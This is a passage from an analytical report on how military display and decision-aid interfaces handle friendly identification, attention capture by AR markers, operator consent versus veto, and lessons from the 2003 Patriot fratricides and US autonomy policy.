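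Other parts of the case apply less well on land. The cruiser had a room full of specialists at consoles, while a platoon leader may have one small screen and no technician. All the friendly aircraft should have been able to identify themselves electronically, but civilians and many allies on the ground cannot. Connections also break routinely, as the Nett Warrior test showed. A fault warning copied from a ship would be on so often that soldiers might stop noticing it.

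Soldiers can sometimes look directly at the person they are trying to identify, which is an advantage. But a soldier under mistaken fire may not share a radio channel with the people shooting, and so may be unable to tell them to stop.

### Showing when a system is not working

A health display should show whether a system is producing correct results. A green light that shows only that the power is on would have been useless on Gettysburg if IFF was showing old returns. The software could test IFF queries on friendly units whose positions it already has from tracking.

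Suppose five tracked friends are in range, and each replies 95 percent of the time when the system works. Two or fewer replies would occur by chance about once in 860 rounds of queries. If the software ran one round a minute and warned the operator each time this happened, it would give a false alarm about every 14 hours. If a fault blocked half of all replies, the warning would appear in half the rounds, so the operator would probably see it within a minute or two. These figures assume that replies fail independently, but one hill can block several friends at once, so false alarms would be more common in practice.

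The display should also keep a short history of faults. An entry such as "IFF: 4 failures in 6 hours" would warn a new operator about an intermittent fault even if the system was working at the shift change. The new watch could acknowledge the list of faults before taking over.

A general warning may still not change anyone's decisions, and it did not in Bryant and Smith's test of late positions. Continual updates worked better for the pilots handling ice. Neither experiment tested a display of network health, but together they suggest marking a fault on the symbols it affects. A track that IFF could not query would then be labelled "unknown, IFF not working", so that operators would not mistake it for one that had failed to reply.

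### Alerting operators when two nodes disagree

On Gettysburg's network, one person saw friendly tracks while others were treating the same aircraft as missiles. Software could compare the labels that different nodes (ships, vehicles or command posts) give the same object. If one node labels it "friend" and another labels it "unknown" or "hostile", both should get an alert that names the source of each label.

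Nodes often show different information about an object for a few seconds because one receives an update first, so the software could wait briefly before alerting anyone. It should not wait if someone is preparing to engage the object. It can also ignore differences that would not affect a decision, such as two names for the same type of friendly truck.

An alert might have saved the first jet, depending on when the tracks turned blue. The legal officer noticed the blue tracks in the same minute the cruiser began firing. If they had turned blue earlier without anyone noticing, software could have detected the conflict in time. If they had only just turned blue, an alert might have helped the second crew but not the first.

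The alert also depends on the network it is supposed to check. If the link is down, the software cannot compare labels, and operators could mistake the absence of alerts for agreement. The screen should therefore show when the software last compared labels with other nodes. A comparison also will not reveal an error that both nodes share because they copied the label from one source or run the same faulty software.

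### Letting an operator dispute a label

An operator who sees that a label is wrong needs a quick way to tell everyone relying on it. Busy voice circuits are a poor way to do this. A dispute button could mark the symbol on every screen and attach a short reason, such as "I can see it" or "friendly reply received". The original label should stay visible beside the dispute, because the person disputing it may be wrong.

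Older research suggests that the display should emphasise this reason over the person's rank. Torrance (1953), cited by Endsley and Jones, found that B-52 crews gave more weight to pilots' views even when the pilots were wrong, and tended to neglect gunners and navigators even when they were right. A private with a clear view of a vehicle may know more about it than a colonel with a map. A label such as "Direct view, 200 metres" would help others judge the dispute better than a name and rank.

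A disputed symbol should stay marked as disputed until someone makes a new observation that settles the question. A majority vote shouldn't clear the mark, because three people who have read the same label could outvote the only person who has seen the vehicle. The software should also group repeated disputes that come from one observation, since they could otherwise be mistaken for independent evidence against the label.

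Giving operators a button for disputing labels does not make them willing to use it. The captain of Sides, for example, never passed on his view that the aircraft near Vincennes was an airliner. The teams in the 1996 exercise that checked with every member did better, but they relied on habit and conversation. Units would need to practise disputing labels, including those assigned by senior officers, and researchers would need to measure false disputes as well as the errors that disputes catch.

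### What happens when the connection drops

When a device loses its connection, it should keep the last picture so the operator can still see the last known positions of friends. It should also mark the picture plainly as disconnected and let the rings around friendly positions grow, so that old information doesn't look current. The device can continue to add what its own sensors detect, as long as the operator can distinguish those objects from the ones the network supplied earlier.

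Identity labels need separate treatment. If a friendly track becomes "unknown" as soon as its reports stop, the operator loses the most important fact about it. But if the device transfers the label to the next object that appears nearby, it may mark an enemy or a civilian as friendly. A note such as "friend last reported here at 11:10" preserves the fact without identifying the new object as that friend.

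The period after a connection returns can be dangerous too. Link 16 came back more than two hours before Gettysburg fired, and the crew still did not have a reliable picture of friendly aircraft. Before a reconnected device returns to its normal display, it should therefore list the friendly units that have not yet reported and any labels that changed during the break. It should keep the warning on the map until current reports have replaced the old ones.

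## Headsets, handhelds and attention

A warning that the map is out of date does not help if the operator is looking elsewhere. The warning can appear on a handheld, in a head-worn display or in a weapon's sight, and each makes different demands on the operator.

| | Handheld | Head-worn display | Sight display |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eyes | Look down and refocus, away from the surroundings | See symbols and surroundings together, but symbols can cover what is behind them | See a magnified, narrow view and little outside it |
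| Hands | Usually takes one | Leaves both free, but adds weight to the head | Both are on the weapon or its controls |
| Memory | Carries a location from the map to the scene | Carries little, if each marker lines up with its object | Keeps track of everything outside the view |

The main drawback of a handheld is that users have to match its symbols to what they see around them. A leader who sees a blue symbol to the north-east has to look up and work out which doorway it refers to. A head-worn display can avoid this with augmented reality, which makes symbols seem attached to real objects. Warden, Wickens and colleagues (2023), in *Fast, Accurate, But Sometimes Too-Compelling Support*, found that people located objects faster with an augmented-reality arrow than with a small overhead map. But a handheld leaves the soldier's view of the street free of symbols when they look up.

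The National Research Council's *Tactical Display for Soldiers* (1997), a study of an earlier Army plan for helmet displays, distinguishes the local awareness soldiers need for immediate action from the global awareness they need to work with other units. According to the study, helmet displays were likely to affect the two differently. A headset could show a leader where the next platoon is while making it harder to see a person ten metres away. The book also raises concerns about added helmet weight, limited resolution and showing the image to only one eye.

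An operator sees a label in a weapon sight when the weapon is already pointing at someone. The sight is therefore a good place to warn that the person is friendly, but a poor place to show a weak guess that they are hostile. Its narrow view can also leave out a civilian standing just beside the target.

### What a marker does to attention

A marker draws the eye to the object it marks and away from everything else, an effect often called attention capture. A simple model that Warden and colleagues use shows why the benefit and the cost come together. If a person inspects similar objects one by one until the target turns up, the average search time is

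search time = a + nT/2

Here n is the number of other objects, T is the time to reject one of them, and a is the time to confirm the target and respond. A perfect marker reduces the total time to a + T. From an earlier experiment, the researchers estimated a at 4.6 seconds and T at 0.29 seconds. With 36 objects, these values give 9.8 seconds without a marker and 4.9 seconds with one. The marker saves time only because the person no longer looks at about 17 of the objects, and on a street some of those would be civilians or friendly forces.

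Yeh and Wickens measured this loss in *Display signaling in augmented reality* (2001). Sixteen military personnel piloted a simulated drone and searched for camouflaged targets, some of which had markers. The markers were either always right or right 75 percent of the time. They helped participants find the targets they expected but drew attention away from unexpected ones. Both effects were weaker when the markers were less reliable. In *Attention and Trust Biases in the Design of Augmented Reality Displays* (2000), Yeh also reports that people noticed an unexpected target alongside a marked object more often when the markers were only partly reliable.

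A more accurate aid can make operators worse at noticing objects it does not mark. This does not justify building a less accurate aid, but testers should measure how often operators notice important unmarked objects rather than assume that this improves with the aid's accuracy.

*Head Up versus Head Down* (Yeh, Merlo and colleagues, 2003) compared a helmet-mounted display with a handheld in two experiments. Participants looked for hidden targets while monitoring information on the display. When the display showed few symbols, the helmet version helped them find marked targets, even with imprecise markers, but not unmarked ones. When the helmet display also showed information irrelevant to the task, participants detected targets less well than with the handheld. The loss grew with the amount of data they had to inspect.

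*Clutter costs in head-mounted displays* (Warden, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) supports part of this. In the experiment, 54 students answered questions about a map and a landscape, with the map either over the landscape or beside it. Overall accuracy was similar in both layouts, but the overlaid map made it harder to concentrate on the landscape. More clutter in either image made people slower and less accurate. The researchers think people tend to prioritize whatever seems closer to the body, which in a headset is the display. However, both images appeared inside the headset, so the experiment did not include the effort of looking down at a handheld.

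### When the marker is wrong

The 2023 experiment by Warden and colleagues shows the extent to which people will follow a wrong marker. Its 56 participants, also students, wore a headset and searched a room for one of 48 objects made of toy blocks. They studied a picture of the target for five seconds, then searched unaided or with one of three aids: an arrow pointing to the object, a small map highlighting it, or a picture of the target that stayed in view.

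For half the participants, the aid was wrong in one trial out of six. In those trials the target was missing and the arrow or map indicated a lookalike, so the correct response was to report the target absent. These participants knew that the aids might be wrong.

| | Correct when the aid was right | Correct when the aid was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Arrow | 89% | 13% |
| Picture of the target | 80% | 43% |

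Without an aid, people were correct about 65 percent of the time. When the arrow was wrong, people who accepted it answered after about 11 seconds on average, while those who caught the error took about 41. An operator with three seconds to decide would have little chance of catching it.

The average score conceals this danger. If r is the share of trials in which the arrow is right, overall accuracy is

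0.89r + 0.13(1 - r)

At the experiment's reliability of five in six, this comes to 76 percent, well above the accuracy with no aid. The arrow matches unaided search at a reliability of about 68 percent, and the picture does so at about 59 percent. Below about 77 percent, the picture gives better overall accuracy than the arrow. These figures assume that people would follow the aids just as readily at any reliability, which the 2001 experiment suggests they would not. They also treat all mistakes as equally bad.

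Participants did almost as badly when the small map was wrong as when the arrow in the scene was wrong, so the problem may be that the aid gives a location at all. Warden and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which soldiers had an aid that was right 85 percent of the time, and false markers caused more trouble in a headset than on a handheld. The two results are compatible, since the small map was also inside the headset and participants did not have to look down and up again, as they would with a handheld.

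The picture probably helped because it gave people something to compare with the object in front of them. An interface could use an arrow to point the operator to the right place, then show the image on which the aid based its label. Designers would need to test whether operators compare the image with the object or simply follow the arrow.

### False markers and missed ones

An aid can mark something harmless or fail to mark something important. Monfort, Graybeal and colleagues (2018), in *Reliability requirements for augmented reality in visual search tasks*, tested these errors separately. The US Army partly funded the work, but the 140 participants were students and online workers. They looked at still pictures of grassland on a computer screen and clicked on every tank they saw. An aid marked objects as tanks by putting icons above them. Its only errors were missing some tanks for one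 group and marking some houses for the other. The aid's reliability varied from 25 to 100 percent.

Missed markers never made participants worse at finding tanks than they were without an aid, because they compensated by searching for longer when the aid missed more tanks. False markers did much more harm. Even when these were fairly uncommon, participants overlooked more tanks than they did without an aid, although the aid marked every tank. They also spent less time on each picture as false markers increased. Compared with participants whose aid missed tanks, those shown false markers were more than four times as likely to miss a tank and twice as likely to select something that was not a tank.

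The design may exaggerate the difference. Tanks and falsely marked houses together numbered 36 in each set of pictures, so adding false markers reduced the number of tanks, from 36 to 9 in the least reliable set. People may overlook tanks more often when there are few of them. This probably does not explain the whole difference, because the harm already appeared in sets where tanks were still common.

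Both kinds of mistake were more frequent at greater distances, especially with false markers. An aid helps most with objects that people can barely see, but people are also least able to check the labels on those objects. Monfort and colleagues suggest that if an aid is unreliable at long range, designers could have it mark only closer objects and tell soldiers to search the distance themselves.

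Marker placement also matters more at long range. An error of one degree shifts a marker by about 1.7 metres at 100 metres, which is enough to put it over the next person. In *Spatial Accuracy Requirements for Visual Search Cues* (Graybeal, Gerrity and colleagues, 2024), 30 soldiers searched simulated scenes for one armed person in a group. Even misplaced markers made the search faster, but they helped less in distant or crowded scenes. Soldiers rarely picked the wrong person, but nobody else in the scenes carried anything that looked like a weapon, so the experiment cannot show what happens when a marker drifts onto a farmer with a spade.

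In the 2018 study, false markers and missed ones had similar effects on trust and reported workload, although performance differed greatly. People with false markers reported less mental fatigue, perhaps because they were putting in less effort. Soldiers could therefore be satisfied with an aid that makes them more likely to pick the wrong object.

Monfort's (2017) George Mason University dissertation, *Performance, trust, and workload in an automation-aided visual search task*, reached a similar conclusion about trust and workload. Monfort also tested a rule of thumb from earlier research that an aid helps when it is at least 70 percent reliable. The actual threshold varied with the type of error, the distance, and whether people only had to find a vehicle or also had to identify its type. A contract that specifies only "70 percent reliability" could therefore result in an aid that helps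 with one task and does harm in another.

### IVAS and its successor

The US Army spent seven years developing the Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS), an augmented-reality headset for infantry that combined a display with sensors and a body-worn computer. According to GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026), the Army produced almost 10,000 units of versions 1.0 and 1.1 but will not issue any of them. The headsets are now obsolete and will stay in storage. An Army evaluation reported that soldiers found them difficult to wear and no better than their existing equipment. GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2026) gives an estimated programme cost of $1.8 billion.

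In 2022 the Pentagon's testing office found that soldiers hit fewer targets, and engaged them more slowly, with version 1.0 of the IVAS headset than with their usual equipment, according to Task & Purpose's *The Army bought 10,000 IVAS headsets. Soldiers won't use them*. Soldiers also reported disorientation, headaches, motion sickness, and eye and neck strain. The Army then produced version 1.1 without testing it under operational conditions.

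An Army spokesperson told Task & Purpose that more than 400 prototypes of version 1.2 had improved low-light vision and reliability sufficiently but cost too much to produce in large numbers. GAO, however, found that version 1.2 had not adequately fixed the poor low-light performance or the weight on the helmet. The operational assessment planned for that version might have settled the disagreement, but the programme did not carry it out.

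The failure of IVAS is weak evidence about markers, because a heavy headset with a poor image would hinder soldiers whatever symbols it showed. But poor low-light vision makes attention capture more dangerous, because a soldier who can see a bright marker clearly but not the person behind it cannot check the label.

The replacement programme is Soldier Borne Mission Command. In April 2025 the Army approved the transfer of the IVAS contract from Microsoft to Anduril, which later won $159 million for the new programme's first prototypes. According to Army Times, Anduril claims its design draws on 260,000 hours of soldier input and will give soldiers "superhuman perception". The company also says moving the battery from the head to a chest plate will reduce neck strain. But in June 2026 Task & Purpose reported that Anduril had not yet produced a prototype for the programme.

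The other contractor, Rivet, is making smart glasses and wants US soldiers to command AI agents through them. Its chief executive, Dave Marra, says it has delivered its first 70 prototypes (Terrill, 2026, *Startup wants US soldiers to command AI agents through its smart glasses*), so the programme was still at the prototype stage as of October 2026.

This time, the Army plans to collect opinions continually from soldiers using the version 1.2 headsets. Their feedback should reveal sore necks and poor night vision, but it is less likely to reveal attention capture. Soldiers cannot report a civilian they never noticed, and people in the 2018 study showed little awareness of how much false markers had harmed their performance. To measure attention capture, testers would have to place unmarked friends and civilians in the scene and count how often soldiers notice them.

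### How much to show

The 2003 experiments support keeping a head-worn display empty most of the time. Routes, messages and the full map can stay on the handheld for the operator to check when it is safe. The headset can show only facts about the area in view that could change the next decision, such as the last reported position of a friend behind a wall.

A marker should not cover the details an operator needs to check it. Four small corners around a person leave the hands and clothing visible, whereas a solid red symbol may hide them. If the object's estimated position is uncertain, the software can set the corners farther apart instead of placing a symbol on one person in a group.

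Monfort and colleagues' results suggest setting an aid to place fewer false "hostile" markers, even if it misses more real threats. The same rule would be dangerous for "friend" markers, because soldiers in Kogler's live-fire test shot about half the friendly targets that the aid had failed to identify. A false "friend" marker can also be deadly, since soldiers may not shoot an attacker marked as friendly. Designers therefore need separate sensitivity settings for each kind of marker.

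### What may interrupt

An alert is a marker that also requires a response, so a false alert does more harm than a false marker. Suppose an aid observes 200 people in a day, two of whom are real threats.

| | Sensitive setting | Strict setting |
|---|---|---|
| Share of threats that cause an alert | 95% | 80% |
| Share of harmless people who cause an alert | 5% | 1% |
| Average alerts per day | 11.8 | 3.6 |
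| Share of alerts that are correct | 16% | 45% |

The strict setting misses about 0.4 threats a day, compared with 0.1 for the sensitive setting. But the sensitive setting flags about ten harmless people a day as possible threats, while the strict one flags two. Monfort and colleagues note that soldiers may still prefer high sensitivity, because a missed threat can kill them. They recommend limiting how far users can adjust the sensitivity, training them in the consequences, or both.

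An interruption is easiest to justify when it could stop a mistake already in progress. The system should alert the operator at once if friendly forces are close to a selected point, the label in use is newly disputed, a cease-fire order arrives, or the operator is in immediate danger. A new message or a small change on the map can wait. The alert should state what has changed, because an operator who sees only a flashing border has to search for the cause.

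### Removing clutter without hiding people

Many displays let users hide whole categories of symbols. On a weapons display, a "threats only" filter would hide the symbols for friends and civilians, whose presence should make an operator hesitate. Software could instead remove written details first, then remove routes and map lines, and finally merge nearby symbols into one with a count, such as "4 friends". Symbols for friends inside the area of a possible engagement should stay separate, because their exact positions matter.

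Civilians pose a harder problem, since most have no symbol to preserve. A headset that marks only suspected enemies draws attention away from everyone else. The software could draw a thin neutral outline that does not indicate identity around every person it detects close to a marked object. This would prompt the operator to look at the people beside the target before acting.

The outlines would add clutter, and the software would miss some people behind windows or in shadow. Operators who came to assume that every person had an outline might overlook someone without one. Alternatively, the display could fade a "hostile" marker once the operator has looked at it, so that the operator's attention can return to the rest of the scene. A small reminder at the edge of the display could keep the operator from losing track of the object. Researchers should compare both ideas with a plain marker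 and count how many unmarked people operators notice.

### When sound or touch works better

A sound or vibration does not block an operator's view and can alert one who is looking the wrong way. A buzz on the left shoulder could direct a soldier's attention to the left without singling out a person there. The soldier would still have to search, which takes longer than following an arrow but also means looking at the people nearby. None of the experiments above tested this, and the buzz could draw attention away from the soldier's right side, just as a visual marker does.

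Sound is a poor way to alert an operator who is already hearing gunfire, engines or radio traffic. On the USS Vincennes the voice circuit was overloaded, and some people on the Gettysburg did not hear calls to cease fire. Vibration avoids that problem, but a running soldier may not feel it, and few people could remember more than a handful of patterns under stress.

Both therefore suit a few simple messages, such as "stop and check" or "look this way". Messages about identity or uncertainty need words or symbols, because a buzz cannot easily distinguish "friend nearby" from "sources disagree". The most urgent warnings could begin with a vibration, followed by a short text in the sight or headset giving the reason. An operator who missed one might still notice the other.

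## Recommendations, approval and the ability to stop

An alert directs the operator's attention to an object, while a recommendation also proposes what to do about it. The recommendation can carry forward any error in the tracks, labels and positions it is based on. The interface therefore has to make clear what the operator is approving and what will happen if the operator does nothing.

### Four stages at which an aid can act

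*A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work that a machine can take over into four stages. A system can automate each to a different degree.

| Stage | What an aid might do | What the operator still does |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Point a camera or collect reports | Add what the sensors cannot detect |
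| Analysing it | Combine reports, label a vehicle or predict its route | Judge whether the label fits the other evidence |
| Recommending | Rank several actions or propose one | Apply the rules of engagement, then accept or refuse |
| Acting | Carry out an action after approval, or unless someone objects | Watch the action and stop it if something is wrong |

Hawley (2017) explains in *Patriot Wars* that the Patriot system's radar detects and classifies objects, while the crew adds outside information and applies the rules of engagement. The mode setting determines whether the system needs an operator's approval to fire. In semi-automatic mode it does, but in automatic mode it fires unless an operator halts it. The operator can also abort a missile in flight.

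The Navy's Aegis has similar modes, according to *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024). Its crews can also turn on a function that removes tracks from the screen if they match preset criteria for false tracks, such as weather clutter. This function belongs to the analysis stage and makes no recommendations, but an error would be hard to catch because operators cannot question a track that is no longer on the screen.

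### Why wrong recommendations can cost more

*Effects of Imperfect Automation on Decision Making in a Simulated Command and Control Task* (Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman, 2007) compared aids at two of these stages. Eighteen participants matched friendly units with enemy targets. An information aid organised the relevant data and left the choice to the participant. Three decision aids ranged from one that listed options to one that gave a single best choice. The aids were right either 80 or 60 percent of the time.

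Correct advice from the aids made decisions faster. When the aids were 80 percent reliable, errors by any of the three decision aids reduced accuracy more than errors by the information aid. At 60 percent reliability, wrong information also reduced accuracy.

A likely reason for the difference at 80 percent is that people using the information aid still had to compare the options, which gave them a chance to notice that something did not fit. A recommendation lets them skip that comparison. A study of eighteen people doing a simple computer task cannot establish how large the effect would be in combat, but later work found a similar pattern. Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014), in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*, combined 18 experiments. More automation generally helped people while it worked and hurt them when it failed. The harm was most likely once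 automation moved from analysing information to selecting actions.

A numerical threshold can set the boundary between those stages. In *Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust* (Scielzo and Lin, 2025), participants in an F-16 simulator used a tablet to direct four uncrewed aircraft. Each mission had five tracks, which were either real air-defence targets or decoys. The tablet showed a confidence score for each track, combined from the aircraft's sensors. Under the experiment's rules, a score above 80 percent counted as a recommendation to attack, and any other score was only information. Participants could also open the readings from each aircraft to check the combined score.

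Half of the 28 participants were military pilots and the other half had little or no flying experience. Participants identified tracks more accurately and followed the recommendations more often in missions where the aid was mostly right. Their trust averaged 3.8 on a five-point scale in those missions and 2.4 in the others. They therefore rejected more of the bad advice, but not enough to keep their accuracy from falling.

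The test was extreme. The paper describes the aid as right about eight tracks in ten in the better missions and two in ten in the worse ones. (A table in the paper gives a different pattern for two missions, but the description fits the results better.) Armies are unlikely to field an aid that is wrong four times in five. Participants also learned after each decision whether they had been right, but soldiers often will not. The experiment compared good recommendations with bad ones and had no condition in which people received only information, so it does not test the difference that Rovira and colleagues found.

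Trust ratings during the missions were not significantly related to accuracy or to how often people followed the aid. Trust scores from a questionnaire after each mission were moderately related to both. But participants knew by then how well they had done, so success may have raised their trust rather than the other way around.

### The 2003 Patriot incidents

*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that US Patriot units carried out 11 engagements during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. They successfully engaged ballistic missiles in nine and shot down friendly aircraft in the other two, killing three crew members. Hawley, an engineering psychologist, was on the Army Research Laboratory team that examined the incidents.

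Two out of 11 engagements is 18 percent, a figure that alarmed the Army. Eleven is too few to estimate a general rate, since the true share could be anywhere from about 2 to 52 percent. The figure also covers only the occasions when Patriot fired, so it does not measure the risk to a friendly aircraft that flew past.

In the first incident, Patriot classified a British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The rules of engagement allowed the crew to fire in self-defence, and they had less than ten seconds to decide.

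Some units then began putting their launchers on standby. According to Hawley, commanders apparently wanted a second look before each engagement. The system could stay in automatic mode, but it could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready.

The second incident happened under this arrangement. Electromagnetic interference created a false track of a ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to ready, intending only to prepare them. The units under the director's command were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's seeker then picked up a US Navy F/A-18.

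An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director, who had not aborted the missile after launch. Hawley considers this unfair and an example of hindsight bias. The director either did not know that the units were in automatic mode or forgot under pressure. The order to bring the launchers to ready meant "prepare" to the director, but the system treated it as permission to fire. Nobody had to look at that track and agree to engage it.

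Hawley traces both incidents to decisions that developers, trainers and commanders had made years earlier. Tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified aircraft, but the crews' training and procedures did not reflect this. Training emphasised drills over judgement, and units often put inexperienced people in key positions. Hawley quotes a description of the prevailing culture as one of "trusting the system without question", and the crews largely did what the Army had taught them to do.

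Hawley argues that an inadequately trained crew makes an automated system fully automatic in practice. An operator who cannot tell when a classification is wrong has no reason to refuse it, whatever mode the system is in. Kahn and colleagues support this by noting that in some of the incidents, Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the engagement of a wrongly identified track. Hawley describes the F/A-18 engagement as automatic, so they are presumably referring to the Tornado.

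Hawley had warned the Army about automatic mode in a paper first written in 1992, 11 years before the event. This makes the warning better evidence than an explanation given afterwards, although Hawley is hardly a neutral judge of it. The two incidents also don't show how much poor training, a confusing control and classification errors each contributed.

Later tests make a purely technical explanation less plausible. The Army changed the software to correct many of the problems and tested it in about 2006. Friendly-fire errors like those of 2003 were still far too common, and the crews' training for the test had gone badly. In 2017 Hawley wrote that such errors still occurred in tests, particularly when events departed from the script.

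### Requiring consent or allowing a veto

Patriot's two modes show the basic choice in approval design. The system can wait for the operator's consent, or it can act unless the operator vetoes. The difference matters only when the operator does not decide in time.

Suppose an aid recommends 100 engagements, of which 80 are against real threats and 20 are mistakes. The operator judges 60 percent of the recommendations in time, and 90 percent of those judgements are right.

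| | Consent required | Veto only |
|---|---|---|
| Real threats engaged | 43 of 80 | 75 of 80 |
| Mistaken engagements | 1 of 20 | 9 of 20 |

Requiring consent prevents about eight mistaken engagements but lets 32 more real threats through. If the operator always decided in time, both designs would result in 72 real threats engaged and two mistakes. If the operator approved everything without checking, both would allow all 20 mistakes. Consent therefore protects people when the operator runs out of time, but not when the operator approves out of habit.

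Whether a system should wait for an operator's approval or fire unless the operator vetoes it depends on what it might hit by mistake and how long a decision takes. A veto may be defensible for missiles heading for a ship, when waiting could kill the crew. It is much harder to justify when the targets are people or vehicles on the ground, because civilians may be present and the system could fire on one while the operator is still deciding.

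The Army later introduced a Patriot feature named Weapon Safe, which requires the crew to consent explicitly to each engagement. Hawley describes it in *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011) as a replacement for the practice of putting launchers on standby. Crews can prepare a launcher without permitting it to fire, whereas the order in the F/A-18 incident had done both. The feature still depends on a crew that can recognise a wrong track.

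Moving consent further up the chain of command takes more time. After the second incident, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing, even in self-defence, without specific approval from its controllers. Hawley judges that ballistic missiles often leave too little time for this, so the decision effectively removed Patriot from combat. No more ballistic missiles came during the campaign, so nobody learned what harm the delay would have done.

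Approval can also go out of date. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) describes a commander who approves a drone attack on a formation of tanks seen 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the formation has scattered, and it is unclear whether the approval covers individual tanks found nearby. An interface could limit each approval to a set time and area, and require a new approval outside those limits. It should also cancel the approval if the object's label changes, a friendly position appears nearby, or the software merges the track with another.

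The approval control should show what it will do. "Accept" could mean that the operator agrees with a label, passes it to someone else or permits a weapon to fire. A control that names the object and the next action takes slightly longer to read, but it could have exposed the misunderstanding about the launchers.

### One recommendation or several

In the 2007 experiment, wrong advice hurt performance whether people saw a list of options or a single recommendation. This gives little support to the idea that showing several options encourages operators to compare them. People may take the first item on a list, or assume that the right answer is on it.

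Lists also take time to read. If an operator needs two seconds per option, reading four would take eight of the ten seconds that a crew in the Tornado case might have had. Several options are more useful in planning, when people can examine the reasons for each and look for one that the software missed.

However many options an aid offers, the list should include "hold" and "look again". If it offers only three ways to engage an object, the operator may compare them without questioning whether engaging it is right.

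### The operator's own judgement

An interface can prompt operators for their own judgement before showing the aid's. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this and other ways of making people think before accepting advice. Their 199 online participants chose changes to meals with help from a simulated AI. These designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing a recommendation and an explanation, but people liked the most effective ones least. Food choices are very different from combat identification, and soldiers under pressure may like the extra step even less.

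The method takes at least as long as the operator needs to look and answer. It may suit an analyst reviewing drone video, but not a crew facing a missile. On a network, a second person could look and answer while the first reads the recommendation, provided the video reaches both at the same time.

Recording the judgement after the recommendation appears is quicker, but it is weak evidence of independent thought. An operator who agrees with the aid may have checked the object or may have copied the label. A judgement recorded beforehand lets investigators measure automation bias directly:

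share of correct judgements lost = correct judgements changed to wrong / correct judgements when the aid was wrong

If operators were initially right and the aid wrong in 50 training cases, and the operators changed their answers in 20 of them, the aid would have led them to abandon 40 percent of those correct judgements. Trainers should also count the cases in which the aid helped operators correct a mistake, since operators who never change their answers gain nothing from it.

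### Added friction for grave actions

Designers can slow down a grave action, for example by requiring a second confirmation. The delay helps only if the operator uses it to check something. If an "Are you sure?" message appears before every engagement, operators are likely to confirm it out of habit.

Kahn and colleagues describe a civilian example, Tesla's recall of two million cars in December 2023 because drivers could misuse a steering aid. Tesla updated the software with more prominent alerts and extra checks but provided no training, and videos suggest that drivers could easily ignore the instructions. US regulators opened an investigation into the steering aid and the update in April 2024. The investigation shows that regulators did not assume the extra checks worked, though it does not establish that they failed.

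Putting the launchers on standby also added friction, but it failed because the extra step did not require anyone to check the track. A more useful step would show the operator the fact that makes the action doubtful, such as "friend last reported 60 metres from this point", and require a response. It should appear only when there is such a fact. If the step takes four seconds and applies to one approval in 20, it adds an average of 0.2 seconds per approval, although the delay in that one case is still four seconds.

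The interface could require a second person's approval for the most serious actions. This adds protection only if that person examines the evidence separately. Refusing or stopping an action should never require a second person or a confirmation.

### When human control also fails

Kahn and colleagues compare Patriot with Aegis to show that giving people a stronger role is not enough to prevent mistaken shootdowns. The Navy trained its Aegis crews to take more responsibility for decisions than Patriot crews did, and several sailors work on identifying a track even when the system could do so automatically. Yet the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an airliner even though the ship's equipment had correctly recorded that it was climbing. The shootdown by the USS Gettysburg in 2024 also involved a human decision to fire.

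Doubting the equipment can also be dangerous. A Navy training manual from 1991, three years after the Vincennes disaster, warned crews that IFF might be malfunctioning. The same passage told them to assume that an aircraft was an enemy if it gave no correct reply and time was short. Crews therefore learned to treat a missing reply as evidence of a threat, even though they had also learned to distrust the equipment.

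People may also be too slow. Hawley accepts that a high level of automation is necessary against an attack by many ballistic missiles at once. Operators who supervise too closely could be overwhelmed or prevent the system from responding in time.

But this is a weaker defence of how the Army used Patriot in 2003. Much of the logic of Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an earlier system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, among friendly aircraft and many more objects that it can misclassify, so automation that was reasonable for Safeguard became dangerous. A commander may therefore need to change the level of automation when aircraft enter the area, even if the system and its crew stay the same.

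Separate settings for different kinds of target would help with this. A system might engage ballistic missiles automatically and require consent for everything else. This would not solve the problem in the F/A-18 case, where the system classified the aircraft as a ballistic missile. The system could therefore request consent, when time allowed, for a target tracked only briefly by one sensor, even if its classification would normally permit automatic engagement.

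### What US policy requires of an interface

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), also known as Directive 3000.09, covers weapons with autonomous and semi-autonomous functions. It has three requirements for their interfaces:

- Trained operators must be able to understand the interface readily, for example because it clearly indicates which actions they need to perform and which the system will perform.
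- The interface must provide transparent feedback on the system's status.
- Operators must have clear procedures for activating and deactivating the system's functions.

The launcher control in the F/A-18 incident would have had difficulty meeting the first requirement. The directive's definition of system failure also includes faulty human-machine interaction, along with malfunctions and loss of communications, so investigators have a reason to examine the screen before putting all the blame on the operator.

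A weapon must also complete an engagement within the time and area that its commander and operator intended. If it cannot, it must end the engagement or get more input from the operator. Better consent controls, with time and area limits attached, would help a system follow this rule.

The directive has gaps in its coverage of decision aids. Under it, the functions of a semi-autonomous weapon can include identifying targets, bringing them to an operator's attention and ranking them. But the directive excludes systems that are not weapon systems, so separate planning software may fall outside it even if the software's recommendations lead to an engagement. Just Security notes that it is unclear where AI that plans and proposes courses of action would belong.

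Senior officials check that an interface meets the requirements before they approve certain autonomous weapons for use. Semi-autonomous weapons don't need this review, because an operator selects their targets. Some operator-supervised defences are also exempt, including those that protect bases and crewed vehicles from sudden or massed missile attacks. The military services still have to test all of these systems and design their interfaces properly. But the exemption for semi-autonomous weapons depends on the operator selecting the targets, which may not happen in practice if Hawley is right that untrained crews consent to almost anything.

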